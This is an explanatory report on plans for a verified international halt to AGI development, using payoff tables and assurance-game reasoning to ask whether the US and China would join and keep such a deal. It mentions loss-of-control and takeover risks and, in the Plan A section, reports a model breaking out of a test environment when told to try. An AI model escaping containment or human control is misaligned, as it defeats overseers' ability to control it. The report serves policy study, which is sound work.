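# Plans for a verified international halt to AGI development, and whether rival states would join and keep it

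## What the plans propose, and what an assurance problem is

A halt plan is a strategy in which states stop or cap the development of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) under an international agreement, with each party able to check that the others comply. Research institutes and campaign groups have published several since 2024. They disagree about how much development to allow and for how long, but they largely share the worry that companies and countries are racing towards systems that could escape human control or give a handful of people unmatched power. They think a competitor that slows down alone achieves little because the others carry on, so they want governments, above all those of the United States and China, to slow down together.

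Whether a verified halt would hold depends on what rival states want. If each prefers a mutual halt to a race, and hesitates only because it cannot be sure the other will comply, good evidence of compliance may be enough to sustain a deal. Game theorists call this an assurance game. If each state prefers to race whatever the other does, evidence alone will not help.

### AGI, superintelligence and training compute

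Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches humans across cognitive tasks, and superintelligence is AI that substantially exceeds all humans at them. AGI has many rival definitions. The physicist Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, finds "human-level" too vague to be much use because it doesn't specify which humans or which tasks. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) defines AGI as a system that combines autonomy (it acts without close supervision), generality (it handles tasks for which nobody trained it) and intelligence (it performs like an expert). The essay's *Appendixes* (2025) classify GPT-4, the OpenAI model of 2023, as general but neither strongly autonomous nor expert, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as expert but narrow. Under this definition, a government could forbid systems that combine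 all three properties and still permit very powerful tools.

AGI matters even to people who mainly fear superintelligence, because a system as good as human AI researchers could do their work. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) warn that AI systems might then design their own successors, and that this loop, usually called an intelligence explosion, could produce AI far beyond human ability within months or a few years. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned of extinction from AI, and they want the halt to begin before anyone builds an AGI that could start such a loop.

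Inspectors cannot measure intelligence directly, so most of the plans limit something that can be counted, such as training compute. Training a model means repeatedly adjusting the billions of numbers inside a neural network until it scores well on some task. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). Larger training runs have tended to produce more capable models. A developer could understate its compute by training a large model, using its output to teach a small one, and declaring only the small run. To prevent this, Aguirre counts every computation that contributed to a model, including fine-tuning, data preparation and the training of any larger model that supplied the data.

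Compute, unlike software, is also physical. Frontier training needs thousands of specialised chips, which very few companies can make. MIRI's *Summary* of its draft agreement notes that Nvidia designs most AI chips and the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates them, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. Governments that control those three companies control most of the supply of new chips. Chips already in use are harder to track, though most are in enormous data centres. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher now at the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that writes AI forecasts, estimated in an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that about 99% of AI-relevant compute is in large data centres that states could declare. The blog Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) reports the same group's estimate that investigators with the chipmakers' customer records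 could locate 98.5% of existing chips. Both figures come from advocates of a deal, and the blog's author wrote part of the plan it describes.

Verification is how each party checks that the others comply, for example through chip counts, inspections and interviews with researchers. *Verification for International AI Governance (2025)*, a report from the University of Oxford, concludes that state checks on what happens in data centres look possible within a few years, given serious effort, even under pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics. In one of the report's schemes, governments would build special-purpose monitoring hardware and install it in the data centres, which nobody has yet done at scale.

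The plans measure hardware in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. The draft by Scher and colleagues would ban clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites. A cluster of 16 cost about $500,000 in 2025, and a well-funded university laboratory might own one. The draft also bans training that uses more than 10²⁴ operations (FLOP) and requires approval and monitoring above 10²². An H100 performs very roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 16 of them running continuously would need about a week to reach the monitoring threshold and about two years to reach the ban. A small laboratory could therefore cross the monitoring threshold undetected but would struggle to reach the banned level.

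A compute cap weakens as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take 10²² in a little over four years and would fall below the monitored range. Their draft therefore also restricts research into better training methods, and Aguirre would let an international agency lower the cap as algorithms advance.

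Breakout means resuming prohibited development, secretly or openly, to gain a decisive lead. The response window is the time a complying state has to detect a breakout and answer it before that lead becomes irreversible. A low cap is easier to breach in secret, although a state that slightly exceeds it also gains less. Suppose a country owns a million H100-equivalents and hides 1.5% of them, the share that the AI Futures Project expects searchers to miss. Those 15,000 chips could in principle finish a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in under a day, but would need about two years for 10²⁷.

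### Four plans

*A Narrow Path* (Miotti, davekasten and Tolga, 2024) is a plan by the campaign group ControlAI, posted on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers. Under the plan, countries would immediately pass laws and set up national institutions strict enough to keep anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years, and then create international bodies that can keep the arrangement in place despite geopolitical rivalry.

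Aguirre proposes a conditional pause. The United States would first stop its own largest training runs and urge other countries to do the same, making clear that it might lift its pause if they refused. Scher and colleagues would instead start with a treaty between the United States and China, which other states would then join.

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a year-by-year scenario with a set of recommendations called Plan A. It proposes phased limits, a variant of the halt plan in which development continues at a capped pace, with scheduled pauses, instead of stopping at once.

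| Plan | Authors and date | What it limits | For how long | Who moves first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A Narrow Path* | Miotti and colleagues, October 2024 | Superintelligence; AIs that improve other AIs; AIs able to escape their environment; licences for models above a set size | 20 years at least | Each country, through national law |
| *Keep the Future Human* | Aguirre, March 2025 | Training above 10²⁷ FLOP; running AI above 10²⁰ FLOP per second | No fixed term; an international agency may raise the cap if it judges that safe | The United States, with a conditional pause |
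| MIRI draft agreement | Scher and colleagues, November 2025 | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP; research that leads towards superintelligence; chip clusters outside monitored sites | No fixed term; potentially decades | The United States and China together |
| *AI 2040: Plan A* | AI Futures Project, July 2026 | The pace of progress, under a ceiling that both powers raise together; a pause at the level of top human experts in the mid-2030s | Superintelligence arrives in 2040; the pause lasts longer if safety problems remain | The United States proposes and China agrees, in 2029 |

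The two compute caps differ by a factor of a thousand. As of 2025, MIRI counted about 30 models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, starting with GPT-4. The MIRI draft would ban training new models on that scale but let people keep using existing ones. Aguirre's cap would allow training runs much larger than GPT-4's. Scher and colleagues defend the MIRI draft's lower cap by arguing that nobody knows how much compute a dangerous system would take, and that setting the limit too high would be a much worse mistake than setting it too low. They treat the number as open to negotiation.

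The first moves listed in the table are less settled than they look. Rodriguez and Cox report that by late July 2026, weeks after Kokotajlo's group published Plan A, he had come to think that the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it.

None of the authors predicts that governments will do as they ask. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the political will did not exist, and Plan A puts the chance that it, or something like it, will happen at 5 to 20%. Kokotajlo told Axios' *First look* (2026) that it is still worth recommending what would be good, even to an audience that will probably not listen.

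### The prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game

Aguirre describes the contest between states as a classic arms race, in which each nation fears that a rival will gain a decisive advantage. MIRI's staff call it a coordination problem, in which nobody benefits from machines that go rogue but no state wants to fall behind. The two can look identical from outside because everyone is racing in both. They differ in what each state would do if it knew that the other had stopped.

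Two states each choose either to restrain their AI development or to race. Four letters stand for how much a state values each possible outcome. C is the value of mutual restraint, T of racing while the rival restrains itself, R of mutual racing, and S of restraining itself while the rival races. (Many textbooks use R for the reward of mutual cooperation, but here it always refers to racing.) The numbers below are illustrative, and higher is better.

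| What the two states do | Payoff | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both restrain themselves | C | 4 | 4 |
| This state races, the rival restrains itself | T | 5 | 3 |
| Both race | R | 2 | 2 |
| This state restrains itself, the rival races | S | 0 | 0 |

In a prisoner's dilemma, the order from best to worst is T, C, R, S. The name comes from a story in which the police question two suspects separately. Each suspect does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if both kept quiet than if both confessed. In the table, a state whose rival restrains itself gets 5 from racing and 4 from restraint. If the rival races, the state gets 2 from racing and 0 from restraint. Each state does better by racing in both cases, so both race and get 2 each, although they would get 4 each if both held back.

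An assurance game differs only in that C is the best outcome. R still beats S, so a state that expects its rival to race will race too, but a state that expects restraint will also show restraint. Writers also call this a trust dilemma, or a stag hunt, after a passage in Rousseau about hunters who can catch a deer only if they all stay at their posts. A hunter who suspects that the others will leave does better to chase a hare.

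How sure must a state be of its rival? Let *p* be the probability it gives to the rival's compliance. If the state complies, it gets C with probability *p* and S otherwise. If it races, it gets T with probability *p* and R otherwise. Complying is the better choice when

*p*C + (1 − *p*)S > *p*T + (1 − *p*)R

Collecting terms gives *p*(C − T) > (1 − *p*)(R − S), and solving for *p* gives

*p* > (R − S) / ((C − T) + (R − S))

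The right-hand side is the critical belief, the probability of the rival's compliance above which a state does better by complying. With C = 4, T = 3, R = 2 and S = 0, it is 2 / (1 + 2), or two thirds. A state that gives its rival a 90% chance of complying expects a payoff of 3.6 from complying and 2.9 from racing, so it should comply. At 50%, it expects 2 from complying and 2.5 from racing, so it should race, even though it prefers a mutual halt to every other outcome.

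The critical belief depends on two differences. R − S is what a state loses by being the only one to comply, and C − T is what it loses by racing against a rival that has complied. When the two are equal, the critical belief is one half. The more a state loses by complying alone, the more confident it must be that its rival will comply. If a long response window lets the deceived state catch up in time, so that S rises from 0 to 1, the critical belief falls from two thirds to one half. Penalties that cut T from 3 to 2 have the same effect. The two states may have different payoffs, and a halt holds only if each one's confidence in the other exceeds its own critical belief.

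For the prisoner's dilemma in the table, where T is 5, the same expression gives 2 / (−1 + 2) = 2. A probability cannot exceed 1, so a state does better by racing however much it trusts its rival.

### Information, payoffs and the security dilemma

An assurance game and a prisoner's dilemma call for different treaties. In an assurance game, credible information can be enough. If inspectors confirm that a rival's data centres are doing what the rival declared, *p* rises, and once it passes the critical belief on both sides, neither has a reason to cheat. In a prisoner's dilemma, a state that learns from the same inspectors that its rival has stopped can race and get T, so the payoffs must also change, through a penalty large enough to outweigh the gain from cheating. A sanction that takes 2 points from a cheater's payoff lowers T from 5 to 3 and turns the prisoner's dilemma in the table into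 the assurance game beside it. Repeated dealings can have a similar effect if each side can punish cheating later, but that threat is weak when the cheater expects to win the contest outright. Both games require inspections, because nobody can punish a violation without detecting it.

Even if the race is an assurance game, states may keep racing. Mutual racing is also an equilibrium of that game, meaning that neither side gains by changing course alone. If both states are racing and one stops, its payoff falls from 2 to 0. Two governments that would both welcome a halt can therefore go on racing for years, each taking the other's behaviour as proof of its intentions. With the numbers above, racing is also the safer choice for a state that has no idea what its rival will do, because the critical belief is higher than one half. Game theorists call mutual racing risk-dominant in such a case.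 A state may also race even when it is certain of its own good faith and fairly confident of its rival's, because it suspects that the rival does not trust it and will race for that reason.

A 1978 article by the political scientist Robert Jervis, *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, gives the standard account of how such mistrust arises between states. A security dilemma exists when the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. The others respond, the first state sees their response as a threat, and all of them can end up more heavily armed against one another even though none meant to attack. Jervis argued that the severity of the problem depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage and whether an observer can tell a defensive posture from an offensive one. Where attack has the advantage and the two postures look alike, even states that want only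 to be left alone have strong reasons to arm.

AI data centres fit the second condition well. From outside, a building full of chips running existing models for hospitals and banks looks much like one training a more dangerous model. The monitoring in the MIRI draft therefore begins by establishing whether chips are running existing models or training new ones. If inspectors can reliably tell the two apart, each state can keep its data centres without alarming the other.

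Jervis also listed what makes cooperation more likely, and his list matches the terms of the critical-belief formula. Cooperation becomes easier when states gain more from mutual restraint (a higher C), lose less when a rival deceives them (a higher S), profit less from deceiving others (a lower T), suffer more from an all-out race (a lower R), or have more reason to expect the other to cooperate (a higher *p*). Inspections mainly raise *p*, sanctions lower T, and a long response window raises S. Fear of a catastrophe that would strike winner and loser alike lowers R. It also lowers T, because a state that races alone can still lose control of what it builds.

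## Working out which game the race is

An analyst has to estimate T, C, R and S from beliefs about how likely a catastrophe is if neither state races, one does or both do; what victory would be worth; and how bad life would be under a rival that had won. People who disagree about which game the race is mostly disagree about one of these inputs.

The comparison between C and T matters most, because only it distinguishes the two games. Much of the literature instead argues about how dangerous a race would be for everyone. Showing that a race would be ruinous doesn't settle which game it is, because mutual racing is worse than mutual restraint in a prisoner's dilemma too.

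### The Manhattan Trap

In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI first. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that anyone who accepts the usual assumptions behind such a race should refuse to race, though they don't defend those assumptions.

One borrowed assumption is that superintelligence gives its first owner a decisive military advantage. This requires a sudden jump in capability, since rivals could otherwise keep pace or interfere in time, and a system that can defeat nuclear deterrence, since rivals could otherwise still retaliate. The other assumption, which scholars of international relations call defensive realism, is that states are rational, understand what superintelligence would mean, and want above all to survive and stay secure, not to dominate.

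From these assumptions Katzke and Futerman derive three dangers.

- **War.** A state that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent has reason to attack the project that threatens it. If spies can steal the research, the rival keeps up and the race gains nothing. If they can't, the rival has more reason to strike. The racer escapes this only if its rivals don't grasp what is at stake (in which case there was no race to win), if it can hide data centres and their power supply, or if the rival thinks it can win, which means a close race with no time to spare for safety.
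- **Loss of control.** A system that could beat every army would be just as dangerous to its maker if it slipped out of control. The sudden jump that makes the advantage decisive also leaves the least time to develop ways of controlling it.
- **Concentration of power.** The handful of people in charge of the system would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies. An American victory might therefore end the liberal democracy it was supposed to protect.

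They conclude that a state which believes its rival will not build superintelligence will not build it either, which makes the race a trust dilemma. Their illustrative table gives each state 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, with payoffs of 2 and 0 if only one races. Read in the usual order, with the row player's payoff first, the printed table gives the 2 to the state that held back, which would make restraint best whatever the rival did. The argument needs the 2 to go to the state that raced. A state then does better to hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will hold back is above 1/9, or about 11%. That low threshold fits their claim that verification could be far from perfect and still work.

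Katzke and Futerman's own worked example is much less encouraging. In it, the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build one, an outcome it ranks as equal to extinction. Katzke and Futerman accept that a realist government would go ahead. Suppose that surviving as an independent state is worth 1 and any other outcome is worth 0. Building is then worth 0.9, and holding back is worth the probability that China also holds back, as the government judges it. This is still an assurance game, but the government will hold back only if inspectors can make it more than 90% confident that China will too.

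### Testing the premises

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, oppose racing but doubt whether one nuclear power would attack another's data centres. Officials who think superintelligence is science fiction won't start a war over it, cyberattacks may not be enough to stop a programme, and the activity would look harmless from outside. The paper doesn't rule out an attack. The United States risked nuclear war over Cuba in 1962, and a government that could see a rival's AI rapidly improving itself might take a similar risk. The smaller the chance of attack, the closer T is to the full value of winning.

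The military premise is also doubtful. Rendall and colleagues describe fears that advanced AI could find an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers or build an impenetrable missile defence. They also report the political scientist James Fearon's view that countermeasures could defeat such methods even if a superintelligence used them. If Fearon is right, the case for racing and the case for fearing a race are both weaker. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) point out in *Against racing to AGI* that losing the race "loses much of its anticipated horror" if the winner gains no decisive advantage. But an advantage that is large, slow to arrive and short of decisive could still tempt a government to race without frightening its rival into war.

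Loss of control threatens a lone racer too, but less than it threatens two states racing each other. Katzke and Futerman attribute part of the danger to competitive pressure to skimp on safety research, and a state whose rival has stopped faces much less of that pressure. The danger therefore lowers R more than T. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is, so their argument doesn't show whether T falls below C.

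The concentration of power would be a disaster for citizens, but whether it lowers T for a government depends on who governs, because the officials who would control the system might see it as a gain. It also gives Beijing little reason to hold back, because China is not a liberal democracy.

The conclusion depends on defensive realism's assumption that states want only security. A mutual halt that holds gives such a state security, and victory would add nothing, so any real chance of disaster puts C above T. A state that also wants hegemony has something to gain by cheating. Katzke and Futerman say that advocates of racing are trying to prevent a rival's dominance and are not seeking hegemony. Yet they also quote Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who wants a coalition of democracies to achieve "robust military superiority", which mutual restraint cannot deliver.

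### RAND's two models

Two papers from RAND, an American research institute with long ties to the military, start from the prisoner's dilemma. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects risk. Exactly one of them will develop AGI and receive A, while the other receives a smaller amount, B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the slower country wins with probability *x*, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both lose *c*, which stands for catastrophe, misuse and war.

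When both keep to the baseline, each expects 0.5A + 0.5B. A country that accelerates alone expects (1 − *x*)A + *x*B − *c*. Subtracting one from the other shows that accelerating pays when

(0.5 − *x*)(A − B) > *c*

The left side is the extra chance of coming first multiplied by the prize for coming first. If it exceeds the shared cost, *c*, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Otherwise it is an assurance game, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game. Against a rival that has already accelerated, *c* drops out because the country bears it either way, so accelerating is always the better reply. In this model, fear of catastrophe can keep both countries from accelerating, but it cannot make one hold back alone.

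Suppose that A is 10, B is 2 and *x* is a quarter. Accelerating alone is worth 0.25 × 8 = 2 before the shared cost, so the race is an assurance game if *c* is above 2. If acceleration improves the odds less, so that *x* is 0.4, *c* only has to be above 0.8.

This model does not yet describe a halt, because its baseline is slower development that still reaches AGI, without any catastrophic cost. To adapt it to a halt, A and B can be treated as gains over the present. Two countries that both stop then get 0, while a country that secretly carries on is sure to come first and gets A − *c*. With the numbers above, cheating is worthwhile whenever *c* is below 10, compared with 2 before. A shared cost of 5 would therefore keep both countries at a cautious pace but not in a halt. That favours phased limits such as Plan A's, but only if capped development really is much safer, which Scher and colleagues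 at MIRI would deny.

Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again in every round until AGI appears, with smaller returns from ordinary AI along the way. Repetition helps cooperation when AGI is far off, because those returns then count for more. If the temptation to accelerate exceeds the shared cost by 2 and AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, the baseline must return about 0.22 more per round than accelerating alone. At a 50% chance, it must return 2 more. It is not obvious why slower development would return more, and if the faster country also earns more from its products in the meantime, the interim returns favour racing. Threatening to punish a cheater in later rounds is also a weak deterrent, because there are no later rounds once somebody has AGI.

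Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models a competition in which the United States and China can sabotage each other. Mutual cooperation would yield the most economic growth, but if the game is played only once, both countries choose sabotage in equilibrium. Root then adds powerful new weapons, repeated play and the possibility of striking first, and each addition makes the competition worse. The model produces conditions for cooperation only when it also includes existential and systemic risks that accumulate over time.

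Root's result complicates the argument from war in *The Manhattan Trap*, which treats the expectation of attack as a reason not to start racing. If the states sabotage each other and keep racing anyway, sabotage makes racing worse for them, which lowers R but doesn't necessarily bring T below C. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr, also at RAND, proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war.

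*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a "suicide region" in which states race to deploy AGI even though they expect a net loss from doing so, because they think letting a rival deploy it first would be worse. It concludes that voluntary pauses are unlikely to work because they leave the payoffs unchanged, but this follows only if the race is a prisoner's dilemma.

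### How much risk turns one game into the other

In *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, a philosophy teacher tries to find the point at which the game changes. The post criticizes, among others, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who thinks breakout is too easy for any arms control around superintelligence to last, and the commentator Hunter Ash, who says deterrence fails unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%". The AI researcher Katja Grace made a related point earlier in *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026), arguing that going fast isn't clearly good even for a selfish competitor, whatever the competitors themselves believe.

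In the post's model, nothing happens if neither side builds superintelligence, and each gets 0. A side that builds alone loses control with probability *q*, which costs everyone D, and otherwise wins W. So T is (1 − *q*)W − *q*D, and it falls below zero, the value of mutual restraint, when

*q* > W / (W + D)

The threshold for the risk of doom is 50% if doom is as bad as winning is good, 10% if it is nine times as bad, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. The author considers nine conservative, and Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the risk at 10% or more. With those numbers, an agreement not to build is at least possible in game-theoretic terms.

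The threshold does not depend on how bad losing is, because a state whose rival has stopped cannot lose the race. How bad losing is does affect the critical belief, which is how confident a state must be that its rival will stop before stopping is its own better choice. The post does not calculate this figure. With W = 1, D = 9 and a 20% chance of doom, it is 44% if losing is as bad as winning is good, and 71% if losing is five times as bad. At an 11% chance of doom, just past the threshold, the race is an assurance game, but the critical belief is 90% even with the milder view of losing.

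A commenter on the post questioned the size of the prize, suggesting that winning might mean control of the whole future and, for an individual leader, living more or less forever instead of dying of old age. The author doubted that government leaders think about life extension yet, though company heads might.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, gives formulas that make the size of the prize explicit. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, uses them in a game about the cost of monitoring, but they also work as a calculator for the payoffs. Let Y be the value of surviving and Z the additional value of strategic control over the other side. Control is split equally when the two states behave alike, and a lone racer takes all of it. The chance of catastrophe is *q*₀ if nobody races, *q*₁ if one state does and *q*₂ if both do. Racing costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. Then

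C = (1 − *q*₀)(Y + Z/2) − 0.2

T = (1 − *q*₁)(Y + Z) − 0.8

R = (1 − *q*₂)(Y + Z/2) − 0.8

S = (1 − *q*₁)Y − 0.2

Gan's baseline sets the value of survival at 1 and of control at 4, with a risk of 10% if neither side races, 20% if one does and 40% if both do. Mutual restraint is worth 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5 to each side, and racing alone is worth 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2. Mutual racing is worth 1.0 and pausing alone is worth 0.6, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Gan stresses that no evidence guides the values of survival and control.

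The calculations from here on are this report's own. If only the lone racer's risk rises, T falls to C's value of 2.5 at a risk of 34%, where (1 − *q*₁) × 5 = 3.3. Above that risk, the game is an assurance game. The next table keeps C at 2.5 and varies the risks of racing.

| Risk if one races | Risk if both race | T | R | S | Game | Critical belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | 3.2 | 1.0 | 0.6 | Prisoner's dilemma | None |
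| 35% | 40% | 2.45 | 1.0 | 0.45 | Assurance game | 92% |
| 40% | 40% | 2.2 | 1.0 | 0.4 | Assurance game | 67% |
| 60% | 60% | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | Assurance game | 13% |
| 80% | 80% | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.0 | Restraint is best whatever the rival does | Not needed |

A government that values control four times as much as survival must think racing is very dangerous before verification alone can hold a deal together. In the last row, it would rather wait than race even against a racing rival, so its threat to resume racing if the other side cheats is not believable.

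### Is a 10% risk of extinction enough?

In Gan's formulas, a one-in-ten chance of killing everybody is not always enough to make a government stop, though advocates of a halt often say it should be enough for any sane one. The case most favorable to their claim has no risk under mutual restraint and a 10% risk for a lone racer. If survival is worth 1 and control is worth Z, mutual restraint (C) is worth 0.8 + 0.5Z and cheating (T) is worth 0.1 + 0.9Z, so restraint is better only if Z is below 1.75. A government that values control more than that would cheat even on a partner it fully trusted. At Gan's value of 4 for Z, the lone racer's risk would have to be above 28% for restraint to be better.

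Even 1.75 makes the claim look stronger than it is, because most of that figure comes from the money saved by not racing. Gan sets the cost of racing at 0.8, or four fifths of the value of survival, which is hard to believe of any budget. Without the two costs, the limit on Z falls to 0.25. This is the LessWrong result in different units. If control is worth a quarter of survival, catastrophe destroys nine times as much as victory adds, and the threshold for a ratio of nine was 10%.

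So the claim holds for a government that would get most of what it wants by surviving, even under a rival's domination, and that sees victory as a modest bonus. It fails for one that considers domination almost as bad as death and total control far better than a draw. Governments that say they are racing to avoid subjugation may still value victory only a little more than a draw, since a secure draw would also free them from subjugation, but they would have to believe that the draw will last.

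A state may also prefer mutual racing to mutual restraint, which game theorists call deadlock. In the LessWrong model, this happens when doom is unlikely and the benefit of winning is greater than the harm of losing. A government might also prefer a race because it thinks racing is safe for other reasons. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Sarah Kreps discusses how faster AGI development could make relations between the powers more stable. A state that believed this and gave little weight to loss of control would have no use for a halt, even a verified one.

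### When one side is ahead

The formulas so far treat the two states as equals, but *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) allows one to lead. Aguirre, whose plan begins with a conditional pause, is a co-author. In the paper's model, a state that races has a 15% chance of catastrophe if it wins, and a state that pauses has none. Pausing lowers the chance of winning but doesn't eliminate it. The harm from a catastrophe is a multiple of the value of a safe win.

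Suppose the winner takes everything and both sides have a fairly clear idea of what it takes to build superintelligence. Under the model's formulas, two equal states prefer to race against a pausing rival if catastrophe is less than 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. Between 1.6 and 8.9 they are in an assurance game, where each prefers to pause if the other pauses and to race if the other races. Above 8.9 each would pause even against a racing rival. If the loser keeps 30% of the value of a win, the 1.6 threshold drops to about 0.8. Doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence also widens the range of conditions under which the states could pause.

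When one state has a large lead, it will pause at a lower level of danger than the laggard will. If the leader would win 88% of contests in which both behaved alike, it pauses whatever the laggard does once catastrophe is about 1.4 times as bad as winning is good. The laggard joins it only once that ratio reaches about 3.6. Between those two ratios, the leader stops and the laggard races to overtake it, which Roussel and colleagues call subversion. One state's willingness to stop is therefore poor evidence that its rival would follow, even when both judge the danger to be the same.

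### More players, domestic politics and disagreement about the risk

Roussel and colleagues expect that adding players would narrow the conditions under which a moratorium is rational. Simple arithmetic suggests how quickly they would narrow. Suppose a state needs to be two-thirds confident that nobody is cheating and judges each rival separately. It needs 67% confidence in a single rival, about 87% in each of three, or about 92% in each of five. The argument for treating the race as a contest between two is that few others have the chips and the talent, but it weakens if training becomes cheaper.

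Domestic politics also affects whether a government races. Abraham and colleagues assume that countries steer their companies, while Roussel and colleagues note that an American administration plays its own game for re-election on a four-year cycle. If a treaty prevents a catastrophe, leaders have little to show voters, but its costs to a profitable industry are immediate. A president might therefore find racing better for the party even while preferring mutual restraint for the country. If voters fear AI more than their leaders do, electoral pressure can instead favor restraint.

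RAND's basic model and the one by Roussel and colleagues both leave out the possibility that the two states disagree about how dangerous racing is. Of the models' omissions, this one most weakens the hope of a halt. Suppose the two states use Gan's values but read the evidence differently. One government thinks that a lone racer runs a 40% risk, which puts it in an assurance game. The other thinks the risk is 20%, which leaves it in a prisoner's dilemma. The second will race even if it is sure that the first has stopped. If the first understands this, it will race as well, because racing is then worth 1.0 to it and pausing alone only 0.4.

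Each government may also trust its own engineers more than the other's, and so see its own racing as fairly safe and its rival's as reckless. Both could then sincerely warn the world about AI and still be in a prisoner's dilemma. Counting chips would not change that, but evidence about the danger might if both sides believed it.

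## Checking whether governments want mutual restraint

Some advocates of a halt claim that governments already prefer mutual restraint to winning, and race only because they can't trust one another. Others claim that governments don't yet prefer restraint but will once they understand the danger. If only the second claim is true, the American and Chinese governments must change their minds before inspections can help.

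### Which claim each plan makes

Katzke and Futerman assume the first claim, since the states in their argument want security and already understand what superintelligence would mean. Scher and colleagues make the second. They wrote that as of mid-2025 neither the United States nor China was worried enough about superintelligence to agree to a halt, but that the political will would follow if leaders understood the risk. They expect most other countries to sign for the same reason. They think even a 10% chance of extinction should be enough, though Gan's formulas cast doubt on this. ControlAI's *A Narrow Path* starts from the risk of extinction, so its policies suit governments that already accept that risk. Aguirre's conditional pause needs an American government that already wants a mutual halt, because nobody else makes the United States pause first. The pause comes with a warning that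 it may end, which allows for rivals that do not want a mutual halt.

According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, an unofficial digest, the United States in the Plan A scenario acts in the best interests of itself and the world, while China acts as it would in real life. Plan A therefore assumes US motives but gives arguments for its account of China's.

On the American side, several "Mythos moments" persuade Washington that it is losing control of events. (Claude Mythos is an Anthropic model that broke out of a test environment when its developers told it to try.) AI then dominates the 2028 presidential election. In an August 2026 podcast from Lawfare, which covers law and national security, Kokotajlo described the flowchart of options that the candidates debate. The first question is whether to race through an intelligence explosion faster than China can. A candidate can say that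 this is crazy, a good idea, or the only choice. A president who races for lack of a choice might welcome a mutual halt but might still cheat on one, while a president who thinks racing is a good idea has little use for a halt. The scenario leaves open who wins, and the winner carries out the promised policy in 2029.

In Astral Codex Ten's account, China agrees because it has similar worries about the speed of change, social disruption and extinction, and because it is losing, so an enforced tie would be an improvement. That is a good reason to think Beijing would prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing (C above R), but it doesn't show that Beijing would prefer mutual restraint to racing alone (C above T). In the model by Roussel and colleagues, the laggard is the one tempted to carry on when the leader pauses. Plan A aims for a deal that doesn't rely on Chinese goodwill and benefits even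 a state that expects the other side to cheat as hard as it can, which is a design for a prisoner's dilemma.

The group gives Plan A, or something like it, a 5 to 20% chance. Individual authors put the chance at 3 to 15%, according to Dave Friedman in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* (2026). The group also expects strong opposition from the leading AI companies, which would lose the most from a deal that spreads power around.

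### Would understanding the danger be enough?

Plan A's FAQ suggests that the Chinese Communist Party doesn't yet appreciate the importance of superintelligence and will revise its position when the stakes become clear. Friedman, who writes a newsletter, calls this an "awakening" theory of politics and objects that Chinese leaders might understand the risks and still choose a weaker AI industry of their own. A joint regime would expose sensitive research, constrain the military and loosen the Party's control. Friedman has no direct evidence of what Chinese leaders would choose, but the objection requires only that a well-informed government could refuse.

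A halt at the MIRI level would stop China from training successors to the models on which its AI strategy depends. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a well-known Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, four times the cap in their draft. ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes China as seeking wide global adoption of cheap, open-source models, while American companies pursue the most advanced models.

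Friedman also doubts that any one set of terms would satisfy both governments. Plan A attracts China by offering access to algorithms and time for its companies to catch up, which are the concessions Washington is least likely to make. A deal that preserved a decisive American lead would look to Beijing like containment. So the value of C that each government compares with T depends on the terms, and terms that raise it for one side can lower it for the other.

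Some officials may never become frightened. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026), quotes the journalist Timothy B. Lee, who sees an "epistemic chasm" between people who think superintelligence implies near-omnipotence and people, like Lee, who don't. Mowshowitz wants the plan taken seriously but agrees that anybody who doubts superintelligence is coming soon should oppose it. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement thinks that the plan makes sense only to leaders who see AI policy and rivalry with China as inseparable, and that most politicians treat them as separate.

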